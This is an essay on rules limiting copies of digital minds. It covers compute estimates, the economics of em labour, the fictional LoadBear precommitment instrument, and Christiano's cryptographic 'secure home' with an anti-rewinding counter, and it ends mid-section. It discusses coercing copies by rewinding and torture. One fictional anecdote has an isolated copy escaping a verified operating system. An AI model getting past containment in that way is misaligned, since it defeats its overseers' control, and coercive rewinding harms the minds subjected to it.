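# Limits on copying a mind: self-binding agreements, their enforcement, and unauthorised copies

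## Copies of a mind: what they are, what they need to run, and why anyone would limit them

An instantiation limit is a rule about how many copies of a mind may run, who may start them, or on what conditions. Such a rule only makes sense if a mind can exist as a computer file. No human mind does, and some philosophers doubt that one ever could. AI models are already files, and their makers copy them every day, but nobody has settled whether they have minds to protect. Most of the writing on limiting copies therefore comes from philosophy, economics and fiction, and much of it is about machines that nobody has built.

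### The file and the running copy

A mindstate is a stored file from which a computer can run a mind. While it is only stored, it has no experiences and makes no decisions. To instantiate a mindstate is to load it into a machine with enough memory and processing power and start it. Each running copy is an instance. The person or system from which the file derives is the original, and anyone who has both the file and a machine that can run it is a holder, even if they obtained the file dishonestly.

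Copying the file takes very few resources. A computer reads it and writes an identical file somewhere else, leaving the original intact. A running copy, or instance, by contrast, occupies processors and memory for as long as it runs. A second instance needs its own share, because once it receives different input it computes different things. With AI models, many conversations can share one loaded set of weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), because the weights stay fixed while the model answers, but each conversation still needs its own working memory and computation. An emulated brain that learned as it ran would keep changing its own synapses, so two instances could not share them for long.

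A holder can also rewind a running mind by saving its state partway through, restoring that state later and running the mind again on different input. Rewinding makes some of the dangers described below much worse.

### Emulated brains and AI models

An emulation is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which matches the brain's outputs without reproducing their causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds too little information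 to determine the state of the writer's brain. For the same reason, a chatbot built from a dead relative's letters is not a mindstate of the relative.

Researchers trying to emulate brains are still working on worms, fish and flies. They have complete wiring diagrams, down to the synapse, for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and models built on the fly's diagram predict how some of its feeding and grooming circuits respond. No such diagram exists for the human brain. The largest piece imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when they released the data. At present speeds, imaging an entire human brain within a decade would take some 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel, and would yield only the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues expect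 that it will never be possible to record every neuron at work in a human brain, so builders would have to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure, which nobody yet knows how to do in general.

In a test of hardware, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. It can hardly carry anyone's memories, because its wiring came from scans that resolve blocks of tissue three millimetres across.

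Whether a finished emulation would have experiences is a separate dispute. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that it would. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness were lost, it would either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade while the person went on believing that nothing had happened. Chalmers finds both hard to accept and concludes that consciousness would remain. His argument assumes that a computation can duplicate what a neuron does. It also doesn't rule out an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, which Chomanski (2022) reports in *Sims and Vulnerability*. Mandelbaum's objection is that consciousness may depend on how real neural tissue converts between electrical and chemical signals, in which case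 a copy at the level of whole neurons would not be conscious. People on either side could still want to limit copying, because even an emulation that had no experiences, and so could not suffer, could know its original's passwords and do its original's job.

AI models, by contrast, are copied routinely, but people dispute whether they are minds. A developer loads the same weights onto many machines, and anyone with enough disk space can download weights that a company has published. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that sufficiently faithful human emulations would be conscious, but write only that it is "not obvious" whether present and near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. Experience with AI models is therefore good evidence about how files spread and how the people holding them behave, but poor evidence about what anyone owes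 to a copy.

### What one copy needs

The amount of computing a human emulation would take is unknown because nobody knows how much biological detail it has to reproduce. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second and 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits of storage. For comparison, the 2025 report describes xAI's AI cluster, Colossus, which at the time had 100,000 H100 chips and a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. It also lists Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chip, which has 288 gigabytes of memory, and the American supercomputer El Capitan, which has about 5.4 petabytes.

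| One human emulation | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| in H100 chips | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| in clusters the size of Colossus | 1/100,000 | 10 billion |
| Storage | 625 terabytes | 1.4 × 10²⁷ bytes |
| in Blackwell Ultra chips | about 2,200 | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| in machines with El Capitan's memory | about 1/9 | about 260 billion |

At the low end, one chip can do the arithmetic for a mind, but its memory holds less than a two-thousandth of the mind's data. Colossus could do the arithmetic for 100,000 such minds at once, whereas El Capitan has enough memory for only eight, if all the data has to stay in fast memory while the mind runs. Memory and the links between chips would therefore limit the number of copies long before arithmetic did. Zanichelli and colleagues find the same bottleneck in large brain simulations today. At the high end, nobody could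 run even one copy.

The report's own illustrative estimate, which models each neuron as five electrical compartments, suggests that a cluster like Colossus could simulate a human brain. The model leaves out the slow changes in synapses that underlie learning, so the resulting mind could not form new memories. However, software that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude.

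Scarce hardware thus limits the number of running copies even if nobody agrees to a limit. This limit might be strict at first, but it would not last. Peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years. If that continued, which is far from certain, the largest clusters would make up the missing factor of ten billion in roughly forty years, though memory and the links between chips have improved far more slowly. Scarce computing hardware also doesn't prevent anyone from storing a copy. Even a mindstate of 625 terabytes would fit on a couple of dozen large hard drives, and a thief could keep it until the machines needed to run it got cheaper.

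### Reasons for a limit

The simplest reason to limit copying is that a holder could mistreat a copy without anyone seeing it. Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another when she lacks something she needs in order to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. A running copy depends on its holder in this way for everything, including electricity. Small children are also vulnerable in this way, but they grow out of it, and an emulation with an adult's mind might not. Sandberg (2014), whom Chomanski quotes, adds in *Ethics of brain emulations* that emulations can suffer "undetectable violations such as illicit copying". Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of a digital mind to kidnapping and human trafficking.

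Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man total power over another person's brain. The offer does no harm if everyone reliably acts justly but is monstrous in a world of sadists, so the harm depends on how far other people's conduct is constrained. This is an argument for institutions that constrain conduct, and Chomanski does not conclude that nobody should make emulations. Such institutions could, among other things, enforce a limit on copies.

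A more worldly reason to limit copying is to protect wages. A worker who can refuse a job has some bargaining power, and loses it if the employer can start another copy who will accept. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), describes an economy of emulations ("ems") who reproduce by exact copying and earn little more than it costs to run them. Most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. His reasoning follows Thomas Malthus: when a population can grow faster than output, wages fall towards subsistence. A reviewer at Econlib considers Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological people but accepts that it would apply once anyone can copy minds like software. How far wages would fall is less clear. Hanson allows the ems some power to restrain competition, and a reviewer writing on the blog Bayesian Investor in 2016 wondered whether that meant pay 50% above subsistence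 or 1%. Bostrom and Shulman see a danger even when workers consent. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members all agree to the terms.

Hanson has also made the sharpest case against a limit on these grounds, in a post titled *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose an em costs $10 a year to run and a cap on copying keeps the market wage at $100. Anyone who steals a copy and forces it to work in a hidden computer then makes $90 a year. Finding such computers might require continual inspection of every object that could house one, so Hanson would let wages fall until the theft is no longer profitable. This is a good argument against any cap without a means of detection, but it covers only thieves who want cheap labour. Someone who wants a particular person's secrets, or wants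 to hurt that person, will run the copy whatever the wage.

A copy knows whatever the original knew at the moment of copying, including its secrets. An interrogator with a mindstate could try one approach, rewind, and try another, and the mind would remember nothing of the first attempt. Trade knowledge is similarly exposed. Bostrom and Shulman note that a group of copies may earn their living from the intellectual property they embody, and that a state whose wealth consists largely of such minds could lose that wealth in a single theft.

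A copy could also run up debts. It would remember the original's account numbers, write in the original's style and perhaps believe the original's money is its own. Chalmers considers a man, Dave, whose brain survives the scan, leaving both a biological Dave and a digital Dave. He thinks it is natural to say that the biological Dave keeps the possessions and friends, but the digital Dave presumably has some rights too. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might share responsibilities as well as rights, such as a reputation. If a court agreed, an original would have a strong reason to care who starts copies and what the copies sign.

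The remaining reason to limit copying is its effect on everybody else. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware, and that people will build hardware for as long as its output covers its cost. Population changes that take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. At an invented rate of one doubling a month, for example, a thousand minds would outnumber humanity in under two years. Childhood would not slow this growth, because a new copy is an adult at once.

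In their account, universal basic income and elections both fail early. A basic income that treats digital minds and humans alike soon exhausts the budget. If everyone gets an equal stipend, it falls below what a human can live on. If the state instead gives each the same benefit per unit of money, the payments go to whoever lives most cheaply, because the sum that would keep a human alive for a day could support a digital mind for a year. In elections, one vote per mind gives control, including over taxes and property, to whichever group copies itself most.

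Shulman and Bostrom concede that restrictions on digital reproduction would infringe a liberty most people think important if a state applied them to humans. They then imagine humans who could reproduce as easily as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would surely regulate it. They might require parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs, or ration permits by quota. If people could duplicate themselves at will, a constitution might make the creator share a single vote with the copies. Their later *Propositions* adds that copies from illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds, to remove the incentive to make them. This last measure would disadvantage copies who had no say in how they came to exist.

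### Three kinds of limit, four ways to secure one

These reasons call for different rules. A cap on the number of running copies addresses wages, votes and welfare budgets, provided that somebody can count the copies, but it does little for a single copy whose holder mistreats it. A list of the people who may make or start copies protects secrets and credit, but someone on the list could still start a million. Conditions of treatment, such as a right to stop work or a ban on rewinding, address mistreatment directly, but they require someone who can check what happens inside the machine. A precommitment instrument is a document in which an original or a holder accepts such rules in advance, intending them to bind later. It can combine all of these rules, and any copy made or run against its terms is an unauthorised copy.

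People who want a limit on copying disagree about what could make one work. Some think published terms, and the reputations of those who keep or break them, can protect a copy. A precommitment document called LoadBear's Instrument takes this approach. Others would rely on cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to stop a holder from running the same mind twice. A third group wants laws that specify who may run a copy, and penalties for anyone who does so without permission. The most pessimistic expect all these barriers to fail once a mind has been stored in a file, and conclude that the only safe limit is never to make the file.

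## First view: published terms and reputation can protect a copy

A person who expects strangers to run copies of him can publish the conditions under which those copies will work, and try to give anyone who holds a copy a reason to respect those conditions. The fullest description of such a scheme is a work of fiction, *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, which the pseudonymous writer DataPacRat posted online in 2015. It is written as a user guide by an emulated man called LoadBear in 2040. In the story, he died in 2028, had his brain frozen, and came back as software after scanning became affordable in 2037. His running copies have agreed to let anyone download the mindstate from which they all began, because they want to survive and it is harder to delete every LoadBear when more strangers keep a backup.

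DataPacRat put the name LoadBear on early drafts, he explains, so that nobody could hold him to terms he had not meant to offer.

### What the Instrument requires

Under most governments in the story, the Instrument amounts to a software licence, a contract or an oath. A holder may not torture a copy or impose unreasonable debt on him for the cost of running him. The holder must either give him a reasonable chance of paying off the debt or emancipate him. The holder must also give the copy uncensored access to at least one of seven listed outside bodies, including the Government of Canada, the regional government of Niagara, and LoadBearNet Alpha, a network through which the copies keep in touch.

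Further rules cover what a holder may do to the file. To edit a running copy, a holder needs the copy's permission or confirmation from a recognised third party that the edit is necessary. To restore an earlier state, the holder needs the copy's prior consent, because LoadBear regards a rollback as much the same as deleting the running copy. A holder who no longer wants a copy should pause him and store his current state, or find someone else to store it, and at the very least stop charging interest on his debt. Only a competent mind can consent to waive a term, so a holder can't get a copy drunk and hold him to a waiver. The rules set no limit on how slowly a holder may run a copy.

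None of these rules limits the number of copies. LoadBear invites holders to start as many as they wish, and his only advice on quantity is the practical point that a holder with a single task should run one copy faster, because two copies use twice the processing power of one. The Instrument therefore sets conditions for how copies are treated and does nothing about wages, votes or welfare budgets. LoadBear suggests that a reader who has just lost a job to a cheaper LoadBear lobby for a guaranteed income.

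The term about debt is the hardest to apply. In the story, the memory needed to run a mind costs $20,000. Suppose a new copy owes that sum without interest and finds work at $2 an hour, the minimum LoadBear advises emancipated copies to charge. If he works half of all hours, he earns $8,760 a year, spends $2,000 of it on electricity, and pays off the debt in about three years. But in DataPacRat's notes, the cost of renting hardware falls by almost nine-tenths between 2040 and 2045. If the copy's wage fell at the same pace, he would pay off about $12,700 in four years, and in the fifth his earnings would not cover the electricity for his ageing machine. Whether the debt was reasonable depends on a forecast of wages, and LoadBear doesn't say whose forecast counts.

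### Why a holder might keep the terms

LoadBear's theory of enforcement starts from the assumption that the holder wants some work done. A LoadBear can do it cheaply, and he works best when he has something to gain. The holder can slow him down or delete him at any moment, so a copy whose holder respects the terms has good reason to be useful. If he also keeps part of what he earns, he has a reason to do more than the minimum needed to avoid punishment.

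If the holder breaks the terms, the copy stops cooperating. A copy who can't reach any outsider treats the silence as a breach. He then considers himself emancipated and will probably look for another server to move to. The holder can therefore expect to lose the labour he wanted from the copy and still have to pay for the hardware.

The copy might cheat too, by accepting good treatment and then refusing to work. LoadBear's answer is that all copies trade on one name. A long record of kept promises makes strangers readier to store and run LoadBears, which improves the odds that at least one survives. (Whether a new copy is bound by terms that earlier copies wrote is a separate question.)

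That leaves the holder who hopes nobody will find out. LoadBear argues that he must eventually delete the copy to keep his secret, and that he may face charges of kidnapping, murder, genocide or copyright infringement, depending on where he lives. This last step relies on law more than on reputation. DataPacRat concedes in the notes that in parts of the story's world people start and delete emulations without legal consequences.

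Reputation also gives copies limited protection, because it mainly restrains the copies themselves and not their holders. The Instrument is addressed to "unknown individuals", and someone who downloads a mindstate anonymously has no reputation to lose. LoadBear mentions no blacklist of bad holders, though copies in touch with one another could easily keep one. A blacklist might well influence a firm that hires LoadBears every year, but it would not deter a holder who never meant to let his copies speak to anyone.

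The threat to leave is weaker still. LoadBear reports only one known case of a copy spending a long time in complete isolation. After his connection failed, the copy worked on his assigned project for thirty years of his own time, then looked for a way out and got past an operating system that its makers had formally verified as secure. The computer running that system detected the discrepancy and shut him down.

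A copy also can't be sure that he is talking to outsiders. He sees and hears only what the holder's computer sends him, and the holder could forge messages from the Government of Ontario. While he was alive, LoadBear devised passwords for recognising other versions of himself, but anyone can now extract them from the published mindstate. He advises copies to memorise a checksum of their reference library, a short number that changes if someone alters the files. This would reveal later tampering, but not changes the holder made before the copy woke up.

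### Does willing work pay better than forced work?

The scheme fails if a frightened copy is as productive as a willing one, and economists disagree about whether it is. In *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviews the economics literature on slavery and distinguishes four arrangements by who controls a worker's pain, actions and income. Under full control, the owner controls all three, as with galley rowers and cotton pickers. Under mixed control, which was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs, the worker decides many details and keeps some earnings. Under debt, the worker has a loan to repay but mostly chooses his own job and home. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights over the worker back to him and his associates.

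Hanson concludes that full control is inefficient for complex jobs, where output depends on motivation and a resentful worker can do a lot of damage. For typical jobs, he writes, "Debt should be good enough." LoadBear's terms resemble this debt arrangement, except that the holder chooses the job. But Hanson also says that full control would probably be more efficient in some jobs, and that if the law permitted slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill all of them. A mindstate that anyone may download would be an obvious candidate for this use.

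His fellow economist Bryan Caplan thinks the problem goes much further. *The Age of Em* argues that pain must be a poor motivator for work in advanced industries, because employers there hardly ever use it today. In a review for Econlib (2016), Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and were powerfully motivated by the fear of execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time.

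In a later post Caplan describes how an owner could do the same to ems. The main selfish reason to treat workers well, he argues, is that an employer doesn't know what they can do, and copying removes that ignorance. The owner starts a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives, and records what they achieve. He then threatens every later copy with horrible pain for anything less. Caplan also expects owners to choose docile people to copy in the first place. (He doubts that ems would be conscious, so this outcome doesn't bother him.)

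In a comment on that post, Peter McCluskey objects that the test only works if tasks stay much the same. Ems may also run so fast that an owner who checks on them once a day sees them only once every three or four years of their own time. These objections are fair for fast workers with varied jobs, but they apply less to LoadBear. His quoted prices are for a copy running at human speed, and many of the jobs he offers to do, such as receptionist or call screener, are repetitive.

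Open release also makes Caplan's test easier to carry out, because anyone can start a few dozen LoadBears without stealing anything or asking permission. In his notes, DataPacRat lists hostile things that competitors might do, including secretly running LoadBears to develop "Groundhog Day attacks", named after the film in which a man relives one day until he gets it right. Such attacks rely on rewinding the copy, which the Instrument forbids without consent, but a copy who doesn't remember the earlier attempts can't withhold his work in protest.

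### One holder's decision

LoadBear's prices allow a rough estimate of the costs behind a holder's choice. The $20,000 of memory loses a quarter of its value each year, and electricity adds $2,000, so renting the hardware for one copy costs about $7,000 a year. With software that shortens his sleep, the copy can work half of all hours, or 4,380 a year, at about $1.60 per hour worked. Without the software, he works half as many hours, so each one costs about $3.20.

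All the other figures below are invented. Customers pay $4 for an hour of willing work, and a holder who keeps the terms gives the copy $3,000 a year. A holder who breaks them gives the copy nothing but spends $1,000 on guarding and checking him. The resentful copy can get away with producing half as much if the work is hard to check. If it is easy to check, the holder can make him work 18 hours a day and lose only a quarter of each hour's value.

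| One copy for one year | Terms kept | Terms broken, work hard to check | Terms broken, work easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 4,380 | 4,380 | 6,570 |
| Value of an hour's work | $4 | $2 | $3 |
| Output | $17,520 | $8,760 | $19,710 |
| Hardware | $7,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Copy's share | $3,000 | none | none |
| Guarding and checking | none | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Holder's gain before any penalty | $7,520 | $760 | $11,710 |

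When the work is hard to check, breaking the terms costs the holder $6,760 a year even if nobody ever finds out. LoadBear has this case in mind, and here his terms need no enforcement. When the work is easy to check, breaking the terms brings in an extra $4,190 a year, which the holder must weigh against the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty. With a penalty of $100,000, breaking the terms pays if the chance of discovery is below about 4.2% a year. Compared with keeping the terms, the holder is on average $2,190 better off at a 2% chance and $5,810 worse off at 10%.

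These sums change if the holder runs many copies, which the Instrument lets him do. A thousand copies in one hidden building would earn him an extra $4.19 million a year, so a single fine of $100,000 would not deter him even if discovery were certain. The penalty has to grow with the number of victims. Charges of kidnapping or murder might make it do so, but the copies' own power to refuse work does not.

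DataPacRat projects that the rental cost of a work-hour will fall to 19 cents in 2045 and to about 2 cents in 2050. If competition pulls wages down with it, forced labour will become less profitable, as Hanson argued, which would help protect LoadBear. A reader commenting under Hanson's post on slavery argues that if an em earns only 0.1% more than its running costs, a monitor that costs 0.1% uses up the entire surplus. The reader adds that even a slight preference among customers for free workers would then drive the slave owner out of business.

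### Holders who want something other than work

Cheap hardware has the opposite effect on holders who don't care about profit. DataPacRat projects that a year of a hidden copy's life would cost about $7,000 in 2040 and about $90 in 2050. LoadBear lists the price of processing first among his deterrents, but by 2050 it would deter almost nobody.

A holder who wants to hurt someone, extract information or see how a mind breaks loses nothing when the copy refuses to work. Suppose a thief has the mindstate of a living person whose bank password is worth $50,000. A week of hardware costs about $135. Even with a 10% chance of discovery and the same invented penalty of $100,000, the thief can expect to gain almost $40,000. The copy can bargain only with his labour, which is worth nothing to the thief.

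DataPacRat acknowledges that copies can still be abused. In one of LoadBear's case studies, a human trafficking ring tries to alter copies so that it can rent them out without their reporting its crimes. The alterations go wrong, and police raids rescue twenty damaged LoadBears. In another case study, rescuers recover three copies from holders who appeared "utterly insane". All twenty-three now run at slow speed in safe surroundings while researchers look for a cure. Copies who have come through humiliating indentures trade tips when they meet, and one LoadBear has written a survival guide with a chapter on hostile holders. In his notes, DataPacRat says he looked through interactive-fiction sites where anonymous writers add their own chapters, and found that some people humiliate a character when given complete power over him. He expects some LoadBears to suffer similar treatment.

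The scheme makes more sense as a plan for LoadBear's survival in general than as protection for each copy. He wants at least one copy to last indefinitely, and he judges that distributing copies widely on decent terms improves the odds. He may well be right, but a copy held by a sadist is no better off because other copies are treated well.

### Short-lived copies

It is unclear whether the Instrument allows a holder to start many copies, run each for a short time and then delete them. This use falls between those of the decent employer and the sadist. DataPacRat raises the question in the notes but does not answer it.

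Hanson expects most ems to work this way. In *The Age of Em* he calls such temporary copies "spurs". Some last a workday and some only an hour, and they cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learn is lost. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book gives the example of a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep before a holder copies her. Each copy operates until she tires, and the holder then deletes her and starts another from the same rested state, so nobody has to sleep again. In Hanson's account, ems see the end of a spur as a part of their lives that they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

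LoadBear's rule is that holders store a copy when they have finished with him, but at the prices LoadBear gives, this would end the practice of renting copies for short jobs. Storing one mindstate costs about $200, which is 125 times the rent for an hour's work. An office that used a thousand hour-long copies a day would pay $1,600 for their labour and $200,000 to archive them.

Consent offers a way around the rule, since LoadBear accepts that a copy may agree to his own deletion. DataPacRat imagines a service in which an em publicly agrees to be backed up, works for a set number of hours as a copy, and lets the employer delete that copy and restart from the backup. The employer gets a waiter or secretary who can't repeat what he heard. But the em agrees before he is copied, and the copy faces deletion at the end of the shift. If the copy has changed his mind by then, the Instrument doesn't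 make clear whether the employer may still delete him, and most of Hanson's economy would depend on the answer.

### The alternative: a closed clan

Hanson allows that some ems would let anyone copy and run them, as LoadBear does, but he expects most to refuse. In *The Age of Em* the copies of one human form a clan, and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. Clan members trust each other more than families or identical twins do today, so the clan can borrow money, negotiate over pay and answer in court as a single body.

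A clan can only guarantee its members' debts if it controls who becomes a member. If a clan of a thousand copies does this without such control, a thief who starts one more copy can borrow at the clan's expense. Clans in DataPacRat's story therefore work hard to prevent unauthorised copies. LoadBear can't prevent them, because any stranger may start a new copy of him, so he protects the other copies with a special term. Under this term, a holder who starts a copy and tries to make other LoadBears pay its debts thereby emancipates that copy and takes on the debts himself. A court in a country that requires clans to pay their members' debts might ignore the term.

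Clans also have investments to protect. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares trained minds to commercial software, where most of the cost goes into the first copy and the seller recovers it by charging more than each further copy costs to make. At LoadBear's prices, ten years of training would cost $70,000 in hardware. Spread over 10,000 copies, that is $7 each, a trivial addition to the price of their work. But someone who steals a trained copy has no training costs to recover and can undercut the clan by that amount. LoadBear avoids this loss by giving away only the untrained mind of the man who died in 2028. Copies who later learn a trade can charge more for their work.

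Uploads have more than money to lose from theft. Hanson warns in the same essay that an upload who loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slave labour in hidden corners. He imagines uploads so afraid of this that they keep their minds in physical bodies, inside skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone breaks in, and hesitate to travel as transmitted files. *The Age of Em* adds that mind theft would provoke great moral outrage and inspire charitable efforts. LoadBear accepts the risk that these uploads fear most, and does so on behalf of every future copy.

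A closed clan can also limit its number of copies. Hanson suggests that families of copies might centralise the decision to copy, so that no member could make enough copies to lower the price of the others' work. Such a cap would serve the clan's interest, and the clan could enforce it as long as no mindstate escaped. LoadBear gave up that option when he published the file, because strangers could go on making copies even if every running LoadBear agreed that there were too many.

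Competition between clans limits how much such a cap can achieve. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer willing to be copied as long as each copy can earn enough to find life worth living. Unless someone stops them, a few such people can pull wages in their trade down to that level, even if everyone else limits their copies. LoadBear is one such person in the market for unskilled work. In DataPacRat's notes, the earliest ems may have formed a cartel to keep their wages high, which LoadBear breaks by offering himself for little more than the cost of the hardware.

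Releasing his mindstate suits LoadBear because the established clans have already trained copies for the well-paid jobs, and he has no money to do the same. He can hope to take the market for cheap general labour before another em does, while strangers pay for the hardware and the backups. An em with valuable skills or dangerous secrets would give up far more by publishing, and the mistake would be permanent, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. A clan that stays closed can still publish its mindstate later.

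DataPacRat expects established clans to respond to LoadBear by first offering him a place in the cartel and lobbying for minimum wages. If that fails, they might press for laws that make every clan responsible for its members' debts, a requirement LoadBear could not meet. The nastiest clans would hack running LoadBears or take revenge on people who hire them. Because LoadBear has published his mindstate, the clans can also rehearse each of these moves on a private copy first.

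A clan that guards its mindstate might still publish terms like LoadBear's as a fallback. The terms would give a thief some reason to treat a stolen copy well, since they depend on his wanting willing work and not on how he got the file. However, he could also learn from them in advance that theft is profitable. A closed clan would do better if everyone believed that its members never work for thieves, whereas LoadBear needs everyone to believe that he will work for anybody who treats him decently. But a thief could test the clan's vow in private by threatening a copy with pain and rewinding it after each refusal.

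## Second view: cryptography and secure hardware can stop a mind from being run twice

LoadBear's terms protect a copy only if his holder wants him to work willingly. A technical limit would bind every holder, including thieves and sadists, because the file would run only under conditions the original built into it. The most detailed design is in a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *Secure homes for digital people* (2021). It describes each step without proofs, but cryptographers study most of the design's components for other reasons, and their theorems show which parts could work.

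### A home the holder can't open

Christiano starts with a person who exists as software and fears that someone will steal the code and run it in horrible conditions. He would put this person inside a second program he calls the home, a virtual house whose occupant controls every detail. The occupant decides whether to hear messages from outside, and in what form. He can pause himself for as long as he likes, and he has private storage and computers for checking signatures or holding encrypted conversations. The house needs little computation compared with its occupant. A trillion operations per second would add only 0.1% to the arithmetic of the least demanding mind in Sandberg and Bostrom's range.

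Christiano's scheme then obfuscates the person and the home together. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs, but nobody can work out from its code how it produces them. Holders receive only the obfuscated version, and the person has to destroy every unprotected copy.

Obfuscators work on circuits, which take one input, give one output and stop, whereas a mind keeps running. Christiano therefore obfuscates a controller that advances the mind by one step, and the holder runs it over and over. The controller contains a secret key, and each step goes as follows:

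1. The holder gives the controller the mind's encrypted state and a new input, such as a message.
2. The controller checks that the state carries its own digital signature, a number that nobody can compute without the secret key.
3. It decrypts the state and computes the mind's next state and reply.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then returns it to the holder with the reply.

The holder sees the replies but not the thoughts behind them. If he changes a single bit of the state, the signature no longer matches and the controller rejects the state, so he can't edit the brain or cause it pain directly. He can still start several copies from one encrypted state, go back to an old state, or stop running the mind.

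Christiano leaves the security analysis to the reader as an easy exercise, though he admits that saying this is especially hazardous in cryptography. He also expects attacks on the home. An attacker can send it trillions of malicious messages in search of one that exploits a bug, or persuade the occupant to hand over his own code. The occupant could guard against persuasion by giving up the ability to inspect that code.

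### What obfuscation guarantees, and what it costs

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing except its behaviour. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this standard, which cryptographers call a virtual black box. Anything an attacker can do with the obfuscated code, he must also be able to do with a sealed box that only answers queries. Some programs can't meet this standard and a few very specific ones can, but for most programs, including a mind in a home, nobody knows.

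Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, which is the one Christiano relies on. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes an impractically slow way to achieve this. The obfuscator searches all programs of that size with the same behaviour and outputs the first in a fixed order, so both programs produce the same obfuscated version.

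The weaker standard compares programs with each other, so it doesn't directly guarantee that anything in particular stays hidden. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that a program obfuscated to this standard leaks no more than any other program of similar length with the same behaviour. If Christiano's controller can be written so that its text doesn't reveal the key, obfuscation will hide the key as well. Christiano's design depends on this being possible, but he doesn't prove that it is.

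Early obfuscation methods made programs vastly larger. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews constructions that turned a program of size s into one of about s^10.92, which later work reduced to about s^5. Even the improved version would turn a program of 1,000 units into one of roughly 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors. The overhead of newer methods grows much more slowly. One of them, Diamond iO (2025), replaces computationally heavy layers of encryption with simpler matrix arithmetic. These results show how overhead grows with program size, but not how fast an obfuscated mind would run.

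In 2021 Christiano estimated that obfuscation would slow a computation by a factor of something like ten billion. He hopes to avoid most of this slowdown by obfuscating only a small controller. The rest of the mind could run under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it can't read, and he guesses that this would eventually slow it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Alternatively, an untrusted computer could do the work and give the controller a short proof that the result is correct. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of two, but he also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. The table applies these guesses to the mind that needs the least computation in Sandberg and Bostrom's range, whose arithmetic one H100 chip can do.

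| Slowdown | Time one chip needs for a second of the mind's life | Chips needed for normal speed (arithmetic only) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 seconds | 2 |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 317 years | 10 billion, or 100,000 clusters the size of Colossus |

Even a small slowdown matters to someone who works for low pay. The holder who keeps LoadBear's terms gains $7,520 a year. If protection doubles his $7,000 hardware rent, the gain falls to $520. If it triples the rent, he loses money and will hire an unprotected em instead. Christiano expects that protection will probably remain too expensive for most digital people, and hopes they will have other reasons to feel safe.

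### Why encryption can't prevent rewinding

Even in a perfect home, the occupant could be rewound, because the holder can save and restore the encrypted state without being able to read it. Christiano imagines an attacker trying a billion messages on one saved state until the mind responds as the attacker wants. The occupant would remember none of the earlier attempts. It could ask someone outside for the time, but the holder carries the messages and can replay an old answer. Christiano concludes that no program on an ordinary computer can prevent rewinding by itself.

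He therefore adds a small tamper-resistant device that the occupant trusts. It contains a secret key and a counter. When the holder submits an input, the device signs it together with the counter's current number, then raises the counter by one. The controller takes a step only if the input carries a signature with the right number.

If the counter is at 41 and the holder submits "Good morning", the device signs the message as number 41 and moves on to 42. Suppose the holder dislikes the reply, restores the earlier state and tries "Your sister is ill". The restored mind still expects an input numbered 41, but the device will never sign another message with that number. Christiano calls this a right to a single timeline.

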